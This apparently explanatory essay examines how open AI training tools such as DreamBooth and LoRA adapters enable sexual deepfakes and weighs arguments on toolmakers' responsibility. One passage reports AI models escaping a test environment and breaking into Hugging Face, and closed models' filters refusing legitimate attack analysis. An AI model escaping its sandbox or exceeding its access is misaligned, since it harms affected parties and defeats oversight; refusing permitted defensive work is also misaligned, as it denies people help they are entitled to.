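# Research Norms and the Misuse of Open AI Training Tools by Third Parties

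## What open AI training tools are and how others come to misuse them

An open AI training tool is published code, model weights, data or a recipe that lets other people train or adapt an AI model on their own machines. Universities, companies and hobbyists publish these tools so that other researchers can check their work, and so that artists and small firms can build on models they could not afford to train from scratch. Some people use the same tools for sexual abuse, fraud or attacks on computer systems. They are downstream third parties, meaning people who use or modify a tool without any dealings with its maker, and the maker rarely knows who they are.

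The misuse of open AI training tools is part of the wider problem of dual-use research, which is meant for good ends but can also do serious harm. Most of the measured evidence on these tools concerns sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos of identifiable people. The usual term for such material, whether real or AI-generated, is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Cyberattacks and misuse of biology require different skills and equipment, so findings about deepfakes apply to them only loosely.

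### What a maker keeps and loses on release

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Training requires software, data and a method, and produces a file of weights that anyone can copy. A developer can publish any of these. A training library is reusable software for training models. A published method is a training procedure described in a paper, with or without code. An open-weight model is a finished model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and an adapter is a small add-on file that specialises a larger model.

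| Tool | What the maker still controls | What the maker has lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training library | New versions, documentation, help for users | Old versions, altered copies, whatever people train with them |
| Published method | Corrections, follow-up work, the maker's own code if unpublished | The idea, which any competent programmer can rebuild |
| Dataset | The official download and deletions from it | Copies already taken, and models that others trained on them |
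| Open-weight model | Later models, the official download page, support | Downloaded weights, further training, removal of filters |
| Adapter | Its page on a hosting site, updates | Copies, and combinations with other models or adapters |

Updating a tool is a weak way to prevent misuse, since users can decline the update. Hugging Face, which runs the best-known site for sharing AI models and also writes training software, keeps superseded documentation online. The page for version 0.7.0 of its *DreamBooth fine-tuning example* carries a notice that version 0.35.1 exists, but readers can ignore it.

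Developers of closed models keep much more control. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes closed models as ones that people can reach only through channels the developer runs, such as a website, so that the developer controls every request. Someone who has downloaded an open model can run it without the developer observing. Developers can also lose control earlier than they intended. Stability AI, which released the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to give approved applicants access to the weights on 22 August 2022. Someone leaked them a few days earlier, according to Casper, Christoffersen and Yew in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*.

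### The supply chain

Between the maker and the person who does harm there are usually several other people. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, draw the chain for open-weight video models, and the same steps fit images and text:

1. A developer, such as Stability AI or the Chinese company Alibaba, trains a base model and publishes its weights.
2. A model host stores the files and distributes them. The main ones are Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, and Civitai, which specialises in image and video models.
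3. A modifier downloads the model, trains it further for some purpose, and often uploads the result to a host, where the next modifier can start from it.
4. An application builder puts a modified model behind a website or app, so that customers need no technical skill.
5. An end user makes the image, video or text and perhaps spreads it.

People with some expertise skip the fourth step and run the model at home. A few developers and hosts serve many modifiers and users, which is why Kamachee and colleagues call development and hosting the bottlenecks.

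One person can also fill several roles. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took GPT-J, an open-weight language model, and trained it further on a published research dataset of more than 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. Kilcher had the chatbot post on that board more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) use the episode to show why hosts find models harder to govern than videos or posts. A model can contain objectionable content, since it may reproduce its training data, and it is also a tool with uses its uploader never thought of. A user who objected to Hugging Face's eventual decision to block the model made the second point, writing that "a model is a tool". Kilcher relied on the work of GPT-J's developers and the dataset's compilers, but neither group took part in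 the stunt.

### Fine-tuning and adapters

Kilcher used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to change what it does. The base model has already learned grammar, or what faces and light look like, at great expense. Fine-tuning adds a narrow skill, so it needs little data or money. For example, a shop might fine-tune an image model on photos of its own furniture.

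Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights and produces a new file as large as the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only some small added matrices, as Hugging Face's *LoRA Support in Diffusers* explains. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, LoRA learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, and the adapted model computes with W + BA. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 4 and A is 4 by 1,000, the correction has only 8,000 numbers to learn and store. The smaller size helps with distribution as much as with training. Replicate's *Introducing LoRA*, a post by a company that rents out computing for AI models, put image models fine-tuned the older way at several gigabytes and a LoRA adapter at about 5 megabytes.

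### DreamBooth, from paper to public code

In August 2022, researchers at Google and Boston University described DreamBooth, a way to teach an image generator one particular subject. Stable Diffusion and similar models could not draw a user's own dog from a text prompt, because words cannot describe an individual precisely enough. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) solved this with three to five photographs. The method pairs each photograph with a phrase such as "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare string of characters with almost no prior meaning, and fine-tunes the model until the string denotes that dog. A user can then ask for "a [V] dog" in Paris or in the style of a famous painter.

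Training on so few pictures also makes the model start to lose its ability to generate other dogs. Ruiz and colleagues countered this by having the model generate pictures of ordinary dogs before fine-tuning, then training it on those pictures too. Training therefore reduces the sum of the error on the subject's photographs and a weighted error on the generated pictures. The first term links a new name to one dog, and the second preserves the model's general concept of a dog.

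Apart from the paper, the team released only a dataset and a procedure for scoring results. The dataset covers 21 objects and nine pets, but no people. In a short statement on societal impact in the supplement, Ruiz and colleagues warned that "malicious parties might try to use such images to mislead viewers". They called this a common problem of generative models and left it to future research. The statement does not mention sexual images or give a reason for withholding code. In *Invasive Diffusion* (2022), the writer Andy Baio says Google released no code because of the risk. This is plausible, though the paper does not settle it. Google had also not released Imagen, the image generator on which the team first built the method.

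According to Baio, Google announced DreamBooth on 26 August, and an AI engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a version for Stable Diffusion. The record of *Dreambooth on Stable Diffusion* (XavierXiao, 2022) dates the project to 6 September, eleven days after Google's announcement. XavierXiao wrote in the introduction that nobody outside Google could use Imagen, and that people ought to be able to fine-tune an image model with a few examples. XavierXiao made as few changes as possible to the code for Textual Inversion, a related method that another research group had already published. The public version therefore relied on a paper, another group's code and Stability AI's weights, and by September Google could not recall any of them.

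XavierXiao released the code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. By October 2024 the project had 795 forks, which are copies under other GitHub accounts. The film director Joe Penna, in *The Repo Formerly Known As "Dreambooth"*, describes reworking the code to train on people's faces, because a film needs the same actors from shot to shot. Hugging Face added a DreamBooth script to its own training library. None of these steps was abusive, but each made the method easier for others to use.

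### How private people became targets

Before DreamBooth, obscurity was a person's best protection, because Stable Diffusion could depict only people who appeared often in its training pictures. Baio found that it could not produce a likeness of him until it was fine-tuned on 30 photographs, at a cost of about 40 cents. He was certain that people would go on to make models of former partners, co-workers and the targets of harassment campaigns. Casper and colleagues gave much the same warning late in 2022. A year later, *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) proposed that people add faint noise to their photographs before posting them, to spoil later training.

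Adapters then made the results easy to share. Microsoft introduced LoRA for language models in 2021. Independent researchers, including Simo Ryu, applied it to Stable Diffusion, and by February 2023 Hugging Face had released scripts for it, according to Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023). Replicate thought the early adapters were good at artistic styles but poor at faces. That weakness cannot have lasted long, given how many adapters of real people hosting sites now carry.

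Kamachee and colleagues describe how the victims changed. The first sexual misuse of Stable Diffusion mainly targeted celebrities. Once a handful of pictures was enough, abusers could take them from a school yearbook or a social media account, and dozens of "nudifier" applications began offering the result to customers with no technical knowledge. They cite an estimate by ActiveFence, a company that sells content-moderation services, that online threads about making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. It is hard to doubt that this abuse increased, but thread counts are only an indirect measure of it, and the estimate does not separate DreamBooth's share of the increase from that of better base models and simpler apps.

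### The scale of downloadable deepfake models

The best counts come from Hawkins and colleagues, who studied the models themselves and generated no images. They collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", from the site's launch in November 2022 to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total, and 80% carried the LoRA tag. Uploads were still rising in December 2024, when almost 2,400 new models appeared. Uploads had jumped that August, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, a newer open-weight image model.

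The term "celebrity" was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models had tags pointing to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. About half of the 2,804 uploading accounts had shared only one model each, while one account had shared 975.

Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, after excluding those with few downloads.

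| Base model | Variants examined | Deepfake models | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7% |
| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |
| Both | 15,349 | 2,081 | 14% |

Of the 2,081 deepfake models, 96% depicted women. But about six in seven of the variants in the table did not target any identifiable person, so a rule that stopped all sharing of fine-tuned image models would mostly block models that are not deepfakes.

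These figures are a solid, though probably low, measure of how many ready-made tools strangers could obtain publicly. They are close to useless as a count of abusive images, partly because one downloaded model can produce any number of images or none. It is also unknown how many of the models served sexual purposes. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% had the tag "sexy" and well under 1% had "nude" or "nsfw", but Civitai's rules gave uploaders a reason to avoid explicit tags. The figures also exclude models that circulate in private groups.

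The same pattern seems to be emerging with video models. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten popular families of open-weight video models using search hits on Civitai and on a site that archives Civitai's models to get round its moderation. One family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of the hits for sexual variants and 41% of the non-sexual hits. They acknowledge that search hits for sexual content in general are a rough proxy for abuse of real people.

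### Norms, licences, safeguards and laws

Four kinds of limit can apply to a tool, and the DreamBooth story contains most of them.

A research norm is a shared expectation among researchers about what to study, publish or release. Colleagues, employers, conferences and journals enforce it more than courts do. If Google held back its code out of caution, it was following a norm, and XavierXiao broke no rule by deciding otherwise. Norms also work through embarrassment. In the autumn of 2022 Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and published the model under Mengert's name. Commenters objected, and after Baio told Kalu that Mengert found it invasive, Kalu renamed the model within minutes and added a note that Mengert had no connection with it. Kalu was willing to listen, but still released another model two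 days later, trained on a different artist's work.

A licence sets the terms on which the owner of a work lets others use it. It may allow nearly everything, as XavierXiao's does, or it may contain use restrictions, which are clauses that forbid specific uses. Enforcement is mostly up to the owner, who must find out about a breach and care enough to act.

A technical safeguard is a feature of a tool, or of the way its maker trained it, that makes misuse harder. *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023) records that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with both licence terms against nude or violent deepfakes and a technical safeguard, a classifier that screened the generated images. The terms prohibited these deepfakes but did not stop users from making them. The classifier hindered even users who had never read the terms, but anyone running the model on their own computer could switch it off.

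A law binds people even if they never accepted any terms and don't belong to a research community. The state enforces it, and it can apply to everyone involved, including end users who have never heard of DreamBooth. But a country's laws apply only within its borders, and people elsewhere can still download the tools.

Norms, licences, safeguards and laws overlap in practice. A norm may ask researchers to attach a restrictive licence or build in a safeguard, and a law may require what was once only a norm. It is unclear how far research norms, including review before release, withholding tools, licence terms and built-in safeguards, can limit misuse by people the toolmakers never meet.

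There are four main views on who should prevent misuse. Some hold that toolmakers should publish and leave the policing of use to others, because a general-purpose tool has too many uses for its maker to judge. Others argue that makers owe a duty of care to people harmed by foreseeable misuse, and so should test, safeguard or withhold their work. Advocates of responsible-use licences want tools to be shared widely, provided each user accepts certain restrictions and passes them on. Others want legal limits, because they think only public authorities can bind people who never agreed to any restrictions.

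## The view that toolmakers should not police use

Many programmers who publish their work believe that users should answer for what they do with a program, and that its maker should not try to control them. This belief comes from the free software movement, which Richard Stallman started in the 1980s, and from the open-source movement that grew out of it. Its supporters argue that users should be free, that tools are neutral, that someone else would probably build the same thing, and that openness has benefits of its own. Companies that release open-weight models now use some of these arguments.

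### Freedom zero

Free software, in Stallman's sense, is software that its users control. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. The first of the movement's four essential freedoms, numbered zero, is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now* gives as the reason that people who use a program to carry out part of their lives are free only if they control it.

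Some developers want licences that ban harmful uses. Stallman (2012), in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, calls this "a disastrous path" and argues against it roughly as follows:

1. Freedom zero limits what a licence may forbid, and exempts nobody from the law. Someone who commits fraud with a free program is still guilty of fraud, so a licence clause against fraud would add nothing.
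2. Where the state tolerates a wrong, a clause will not stop it. Developers can enforce a licence only through the state, and a state that practises torture will ignore a clause against torture.
3. People disagree about which uses are wrong. Stallman supports medical experiments on animals and does not want animal-rights campaigners to ban them by licence.
4. If every developer added personal bans, nobody could rely on a system built from hundreds of components. Users would have to check every licence before each task, and most would switch to proprietary software.
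5. Even a ban that worked would be wrong, because it would give developers power over other people's activities. Nobody should accept a pen that came with conditions about what to write.

The open-source movement adopted the same rule for more commercial reasons. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists the conditions that a licence must meet to count as open source. Under clause 6, a licence may not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. According to the accompanying note, the main aim was to let companies use the software. The note does not address harmful uses, although the clause protects them too. The definition is not a law, so developers may ban any use they like, provided they do not call the result open source.

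Defenders of the rule have since given it a moral basis. In March 2020 Coraline Ada Ehmke, a leader of the Ethical Source movement, which promotes licences with ethical conditions, wrote to the Initiative's mailing list that "evil people" do not enjoy the same full rights as everyone else anywhere. Nelson (2020), in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, replied that they keep their freedom of speech, and that the definition should not exclude them either. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because freedom of speech restrains governments and does not oblige a private person to lend anyone a printing press. The blog post *I don't want my software to kill people* takes the opposing view that people who give their work away should have the right to restrict its use.

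Stallman's point about enforcement is the most persuasive of the five. Another developer's post, *stop evil*, adds that powerful organisations will ignore a restrictive licence while well-meaning users do extra work to comply with it. But many users fall between the secret police and the conscientious hobbyist. *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?*, a Stack Overflow essay by the software researcher David Gray Widder, reports Ehmke's argument that companies and their lawyers care a great deal about licence terms. The point about moral disagreement is strong for meat processing but much weaker for sexual deepfakes of real people, which few people openly defend.

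Stallman also concedes that developers decide what functions to build and have no duty to build any that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. Freedom zero is therefore an argument only against controlling use through licence clauses. A developer who accepts all five steps can still leave out a feature, refuse to help a user or publish nothing.

### A deepfake project under a free licence

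Developers who follow freedom zero often believe that it restricts them more than this. For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven developers, moderators and users of an open-source program for making deepfake videos. They chose the project because its leaders had taken a public stand on ethics. They recruited participants through its chat server, and all eleven were men. Although the interviews are good evidence of how unusually conscientious developers reason, they don't generalize well to open source as a whole.

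The project grew out of a face-swapping algorithm that an anonymous user had posted on Reddit. Its later leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone run and change a program but requires people who distribute a changed version to do so on the same terms. One leader, who had helped choose the licence, lamented, "We've got very limited control". By then they could not change the licence, because doing so would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. A moderator also thought that giving up open source would "kill the project".

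The leaders had also discussed technical limits, including a filter to block pornographic material and a watermark to identify the videos as fake. The GPL allowed both but guaranteed that others could remove them, so several interviewees saw no point in adding them. One leader expected a filter to do harm, because someone would fork the project and users would move to a copy without a filter, ethical guidelines or moderators.

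This objection is serious because it concerns the victims and not the developers' principles, but it was a guess. Another interviewee guessed the opposite, that most people who want to make abusive pornography have little interest in how the software works, so a restriction would stop many of them and only very good programmers would get round it. Widder later called such a restriction a "speed bump" in an interview with the Open Source Initiative, and argued that preventing even 10% of harmful uses would matter to the women concerned. But one good programmer can remove the restriction and share the altered copy with everyone else, so the restriction works only while that copy is hard to find or hard to use.

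The project did enforce norms in its own forums, where it had control. It stated publicly that the software was not for changing faces without consent or for deceiving viewers. Anyone who even discussed sexual content on the chat server faced an immediate ban. Leaders refused technical help to people who wanted to make pornography, even those who claimed to have consent, because they could not check the claim. Withholding help mattered because the program took a good deal of manual work to set up.

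These norms had gaps. One leader acknowledged that people making pornography would not mention it. Another sometimes saw signs of pornographic use in crash reports and ignored them because the reports were useful for fixing the software. The norms also came partly from outside pressure. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login wall. According to one leader, the public statement was a response to those measures, and GitHub required a code of conduct before it would lift the wall. So a community committed to freedom zero can police its own forums, but it is less clear that this one would have done so without outside pressure.

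### Is a tool neutral?

"If I painted something offensive, you can't blame the paint manufacturer", one interviewee told Widder and colleagues. Others made the same comparison with Photoshop. The argument is that a tool has good and bad uses, that the user chooses between them, and that blame belongs to whoever makes the choice, so the toolmaker, who didn't make it, deserves none.

A tool's design affects which uses are easy, and so how many people choose them, even though the choice is the user's. In the podcast, Widder gives the example that a gun can be thrown like a frisbee and a frisbee can kill, but each is poorly suited to the other's purpose. A developer who cuts the time it takes to make a convincing face swap from a week to an hour has made every use of face swaps more common, including the abusive ones.

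The neutrality argument weakens as tools become more specialised. It works well for a general training library, which is close to Stallman's pen because its maker cannot guess what most people will train. A face-swapping program has a narrower purpose, though film-makers and satirists have good uses for it. An adapter that reproduces one private person's face is narrower still, and its uploader has already picked the target. The argument fails completely for an app that exists to undress people in photographs, because almost the only choice left to the user is whom to abuse.

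Even defenders of openness distinguish between general models and those tailored to harmful uses. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), written partly by employees of GitHub, Hugging Face and Meta, lists many benefits of open weights. It says that stopping the spread of general image models is generally unfeasible, but calls a crackdown on models tailored to making non-consensual intimate imagery "feasible and warranted".

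The deepfake project's leaders did not fully believe in neutrality either. They turned some people away, which they would have had no reason to do if users carried all the responsibility.

### Would someone else have built it?

Several of the eleven interviewees also thought that deepfake software would spread whatever they did. The algorithm was public and rival projects were improving it. They reasoned that if this project closed, its users would go elsewhere and no harm would be prevented. This reasoning easily leads to the conclusion that nobody is to blame for a harm they could not have prevented. One leader, discussing a likely attempt to influence an election with the software, said that those responsible would otherwise have used another app.

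The factual part of this argument is sometimes right. DreamBooth, for instance, was public within eleven days. But that speed depended on what particular people had already chosen to publish, and each of them could say the next step was coming anyway, partly because of the others' work.

Substitutes may also be slower, worse or harder to use, and a delay can spare some victims. Widder points out that open-source projects are usually short of labour, so a volunteer who works on something else slows them down. The leaders' own ambitions support this, as one wanted to make a difficult area of computer science "as accessible as possible for people". If this work helps thousands of artists, it probably helps abusers too.

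The moral part of the argument is weaker. A getaway driver is still guilty even if the robbers had a second driver waiting. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong about AI developers, objects that this reasoning is anti-cooperative because each developer points to the others, and together they produce a risk that none would defend. If misuse would happen anyway, one person may do much less good by abstaining, but contributing to it is still harmful.

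The availability of substitutes still matters for policy. If a close substitute is easy to get, withdrawing a tool inconveniences honest users and protects almost nobody. This is a good reason to expect little from one maker's restraint, and for makers to act together where they can.

### The benefits of openness

Opponents of policing also make a positive case. Its most prominent recent statement is Nvidia's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that 235 companies, including Amazon and OpenAI, had signed it by early August. Many of the signatories sell chips, computing or models and would profit from wider use of open weights. One is Black Forest Labs, whose Flux model is a common base for deepfake adapters. This financial interest is a reason to look for support from other sources, though it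 does not make the signatories wrong.

Access is the easiest benefit to establish. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at the cloud prices of February 2024, far more than most universities and small firms can afford. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that cost. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and speakers of a neglected language can adapt one that its developer never tuned for them. Open weights also spread the power to decide what a model may do. Stallman's point about moral disagreement applies here, because the developer of a closed model sets one policy for everybody. Some legitimate research violates such policies. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters.

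Scrutiny is also a benefit, but it protects against only some harms. Widder and colleagues distinguish implementation harms from use harms. An implementation harm, such as a biased prediction or a privacy leak, comes from a fault in the code, data or algorithm, and a developer can fix it without changing what the system is for. A use harm comes from the purpose someone uses the system for, and can occur even when the system works perfectly. Open code lets outsiders find faults and trace each line to its author. One interviewee recalled that someone had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in a closed deepfake app, which is much harder to do in code that everyone can read. But outsiders can't tell from the code who is using it or on whom, and debugging a face-swapping program improves every face swap, consensual or not. Widder and colleagues see the two kinds of harm as ends of a continuum, since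 design choices also influence use.

Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers scrutinizing an AI model often need its training data as well as its weights, for example to find out where a bias came from. They also note that developers of open-weight models commonly keep this data private.

Hugging Face's response to a break-in in July 2026 illustrates the argument from defence. OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the company's systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reports that it first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, which also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive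 data in-house.

The episode is strong evidence that defenders sometimes need a capable model that they control, but it is not evidence against every limit on use. A licence clause forbidding attacks, for instance, would not have hindered Hugging Face. The episode also concerns cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders can use the same tool, whereas a woman whose face appears in a sexual deepfake gains little protection from owning a copy of the program that made it.

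Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, objects that developers cannot revoke or update weights after releasing them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports Nvidia's answer that the risks of misuse are "not unique to open systems". That is correct, but it does not address Amodei's point about losing control, and the letter itself says that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

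### What one more release adds

The most careful argument for openness is based on marginal risk, which is the extra harm a release makes likely beyond the harm already possible with closed models, older software or a web search. If a language model only repeats what is in an encyclopedia, its marginal risk is close to zero, even if the text looks alarming.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating the added risk. An analyst should name the threat and the likely attackers, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defences could counter it, and state the remaining assumptions. They applied this standard to seven earlier studies of misuse, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six studies could not by themselves establish an increase in risk, not that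 the studies were mistaken. They then worked through two threats, with very different results.

| | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual deepfakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existing risk | Attackers had long used automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping apps; one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images |
| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Removal of known images by platforms |
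| What open models added | No known successful use by attackers | Models of specific people that non-experts could use |
| Prospects for new defences | Good, since defenders can use AI too | Poor for general models, better for specialised ones |
| Marginal risk, early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

So marginal risk counts against openness in the area with the best evidence, although people usually cite it in favour of release. The low 2024 estimate for software flaws no longer describes the present. It was based on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. In 2026, models broke into Hugging Face through a flaw previously unknown to defenders. Those models were not open-weight, so the attack is not a direct measure of the risk that open release adds. But *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published by Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the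 best open models are only about six months behind the closed ones.

The choice of baseline can also determine how risky a release appears. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparison with a world without modern AI from comparison with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Under the second approach, every release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases each made some kind of abuse 5% more common than it was before, no single release would look alarming, but that abuse would end up 63% more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of the same cumulative effect from successive open-weight releases.

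OpenAI faced this choice with gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says the company gave extra weight to added harm because it could do little after release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with available open and closed models, including three Chinese open-weight ones, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous, and released it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this comparison, which OpenAI made without outside oversight, a "moving target".

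Marginal risk is nevertheless the best argument in this debate, because evidence can count against it. Anyone who relies on it must be ready to hold back a release, whereas freedom zero and neutrality can be used to defend any release. Kapoor and colleagues add that their method is not a complete guide to release, since it does not weigh added risk against added benefit or cover unforeseen dangers.

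Z.ai has moved in this direction. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones and lighter checks for those well behind. The company let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

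## The view that toolmakers owe a duty of care

Z.ai voluntarily tested GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights. Many ethicists think that the makers of risky tools are obliged to take such precautions, because they share responsibility for misuse they could have foreseen. On this view, makers owe a duty of care, a moral duty to take reasonable steps to avoid contributing to harm, whether or not a court would enforce it.

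Most of the thinking behind this view comes from biology, where philosophers asked what scientists owe the public when a study of a virus could help someone make a weapon.

### What counts as dual-use research

Dual-use research is meant for good ends but open to seriously harmful use by others. In a standard example, Australian scientists altered a mouse virus to try to control mouse pests by making them infertile. The altered virus unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. The team published its methods in 2001, which raised the fear that someone might apply them to smallpox.

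Almost any knowledge has some harmful use, so the term "dual use" needs a limit. In Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), Michael Selgelid focuses mainly on research whose misuse could be catastrophic. Seumas Miller's chapter in the same book adds that the research must provide a new means of harm. The first baseball bat does not qualify, because people could already hit each other with solid objects. Miller also excludes accidents, which involve no malicious user, and weapons, whose main use is to harm.

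DreamBooth probably does not pass Miller's test. The means of harm was new, but a sexual deepfake devastates one person at a time and does not threaten thousands of lives. Thomas Douglas's *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* (2014) gives a definition that fits better. A dual-use problem arises when a project is likely to create or spread knowledge that people could use well or badly, and the risk of bad use is high enough to make it unclear whether the project is permissible. This definition does not require a catastrophe, so the general argument carries over from viruses to image tools. The case for drastic restrictions carries over much less, because it depends on how bad the worst outcome could be.

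### Why good intentions are not enough

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, Heather Douglas (2003) starts from the ordinary moral view that people are responsible for some harms they never intended. People are reckless when they knowingly take an unjustified risk with others' safety, and negligent when they fail to notice a risk they should have noticed. A farmer who burns brush in a dry summer without thinking about how to control the fire is negligent if it spreads to a neighbour's land. If the farmer sees the danger and lights the fire anyway, that is reckless.

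Negligence is hard to judge because it depends on how much foresight we should expect. Heather Douglas thinks this is easier to decide for scientists than for most people, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work, and their colleagues can judge what anyone in the field ought to have noticed. The DreamBooth paper briefly warns about misuse, so the researchers had not overlooked it altogether. The remaining question is whether they were justified in taking the risk, and the same question applies to the programmers who later made the method easier to use on faces.

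Many scientists have claimed an exemption from this kind of judgement. Percy Bridgman, a physicist and Nobel laureate, argued soon after the first atomic bombs that research could accept no handicaps. Thomas Douglas calls the general position scientific isolationism, roughly the view that scientists may make their decisions without morally assessing how people are likely to use the results.

Heather Douglas compares scientists with defence lawyers, who need not report a client's past crimes. Lawyers can have that exemption because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Nobody has the corresponding job of watching for harm in research, and anyone who took it on would have to supervise scientists closely enough to take away most of their autonomy. Knowledge is also not valuable enough to override everything else, since no one would hand over children for chemical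 experiments.

This reasoning is, if anything, more convincing for tools than for theories. Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, reports the philosopher Hans Jonas's argument that science could claim complete freedom only while it was pure contemplation, and that most of it is now inseparable from technology. A script that trains a model on somebody's photographs is technology. Ehni also reports the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's objection that bans on research are too easy to break, especially across borders. That objection concerns whether restraint works, so it doesn't show that a maker who contributes to harm has done nothing wrong.

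### The conditions of due care

A duty of care needs limits, because makers could not publish their work if they had to answer for every misuse. In *Taking due care*, Kuhlau and colleagues (2008) proposed five criteria for preventable harm and judged six possible obligations of life scientists against them. They concluded that preventing or responding to bioterrorism was beyond scientists' responsibility. They found it more reasonable, though not unconditionally so, to expect scientists to consider the possible harms of their research, protect access to sensitive materials and knowledge, and report worrying activities. According to The Ethics Blog, Kuhlau's later doctoral thesis added that scientists should be prepared to occasionally limit the spread of their results.

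In this literature, how much a maker owes depends mainly on whether the misuse was foreseeable, how severe it would be, whether the maker could prevent it, and how burdensome prevention would be.

**Foreseeability.** Kuhlau and colleagues limit the duty to harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. Suzanne Uniacke, another contributor to Rappert and Selgelid, requires only reasonable foresight, and notes that makers often cannot estimate the probability of misuse because it depends on other people's choices. For deepfakes this difference no longer matters much. Kamachee and colleagues report that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, though these also cover other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming guides. A developer who releases a tool that can make deepfakes today cannot plead ignorance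 of the risk, as one might have in early 2022.

The more harm a misuse would do, the more precaution it justifies. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) calls for oversight or constraint in proportion to the risk. In biology, a single misuse might kill millions, so a duty of care can exist even when misuse is unlikely. Each deepfake harms far fewer people, but there are a great many of them.

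**Ability to prevent harm.** Ehni points out that people are responsible only for what they can control. The maker of an open tool gives up most control on release, so most of the duty applies before then. Kamachee and colleagues apply this idea to video generators, arguing that developers who train a realistic model without filtering out sexual material, omit adequate safeguards and then publish the weights "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm". This charge depends on safeguards being able to reduce the harm, since developers would not be negligent for omitting ones that made no difference.

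Miller defends a "no means to harm" principle, under which people should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm. The principle has exceptions, such as arming the police. Uniacke adds that anyone who foresees a bad effect should try to achieve the good effect without the bad one if they can. A maker need not abandon a valuable tool to reduce risk slightly, but has little excuse for refusing an easy precaution.

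A toolmaker can combine these conditions by calculating expected value, which Thomas Douglas discusses in a chapter of the same book. The maker lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value of each by its probability, and adds up the results. Suppose a release would bring benefits worth 100 units and carry a 1% chance of harm worth 5,000. The expected harm is 50, so the release would be expected to do more good than harm. If the chance were 3%, the expected harm would be 150, which is more than the benefits.

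Few makers can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. Michael Smithson's chapter reports that when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range typically contains it less than half the time. Experts are overconfident too. But a maker can sometimes act well without knowing the exact risk. If a safeguard reduced the benefits in the example by 10 units and halved the chance of harm, the release would have a net benefit of 65 units at a 1% risk and 15 units at a 3% risk. This is probably the best argument for modest precautions, because it does not depend on an accurate forecast. It is a weaker argument for withholding a tool entirely, which gives up all the benefits.

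### When someone else does the harm

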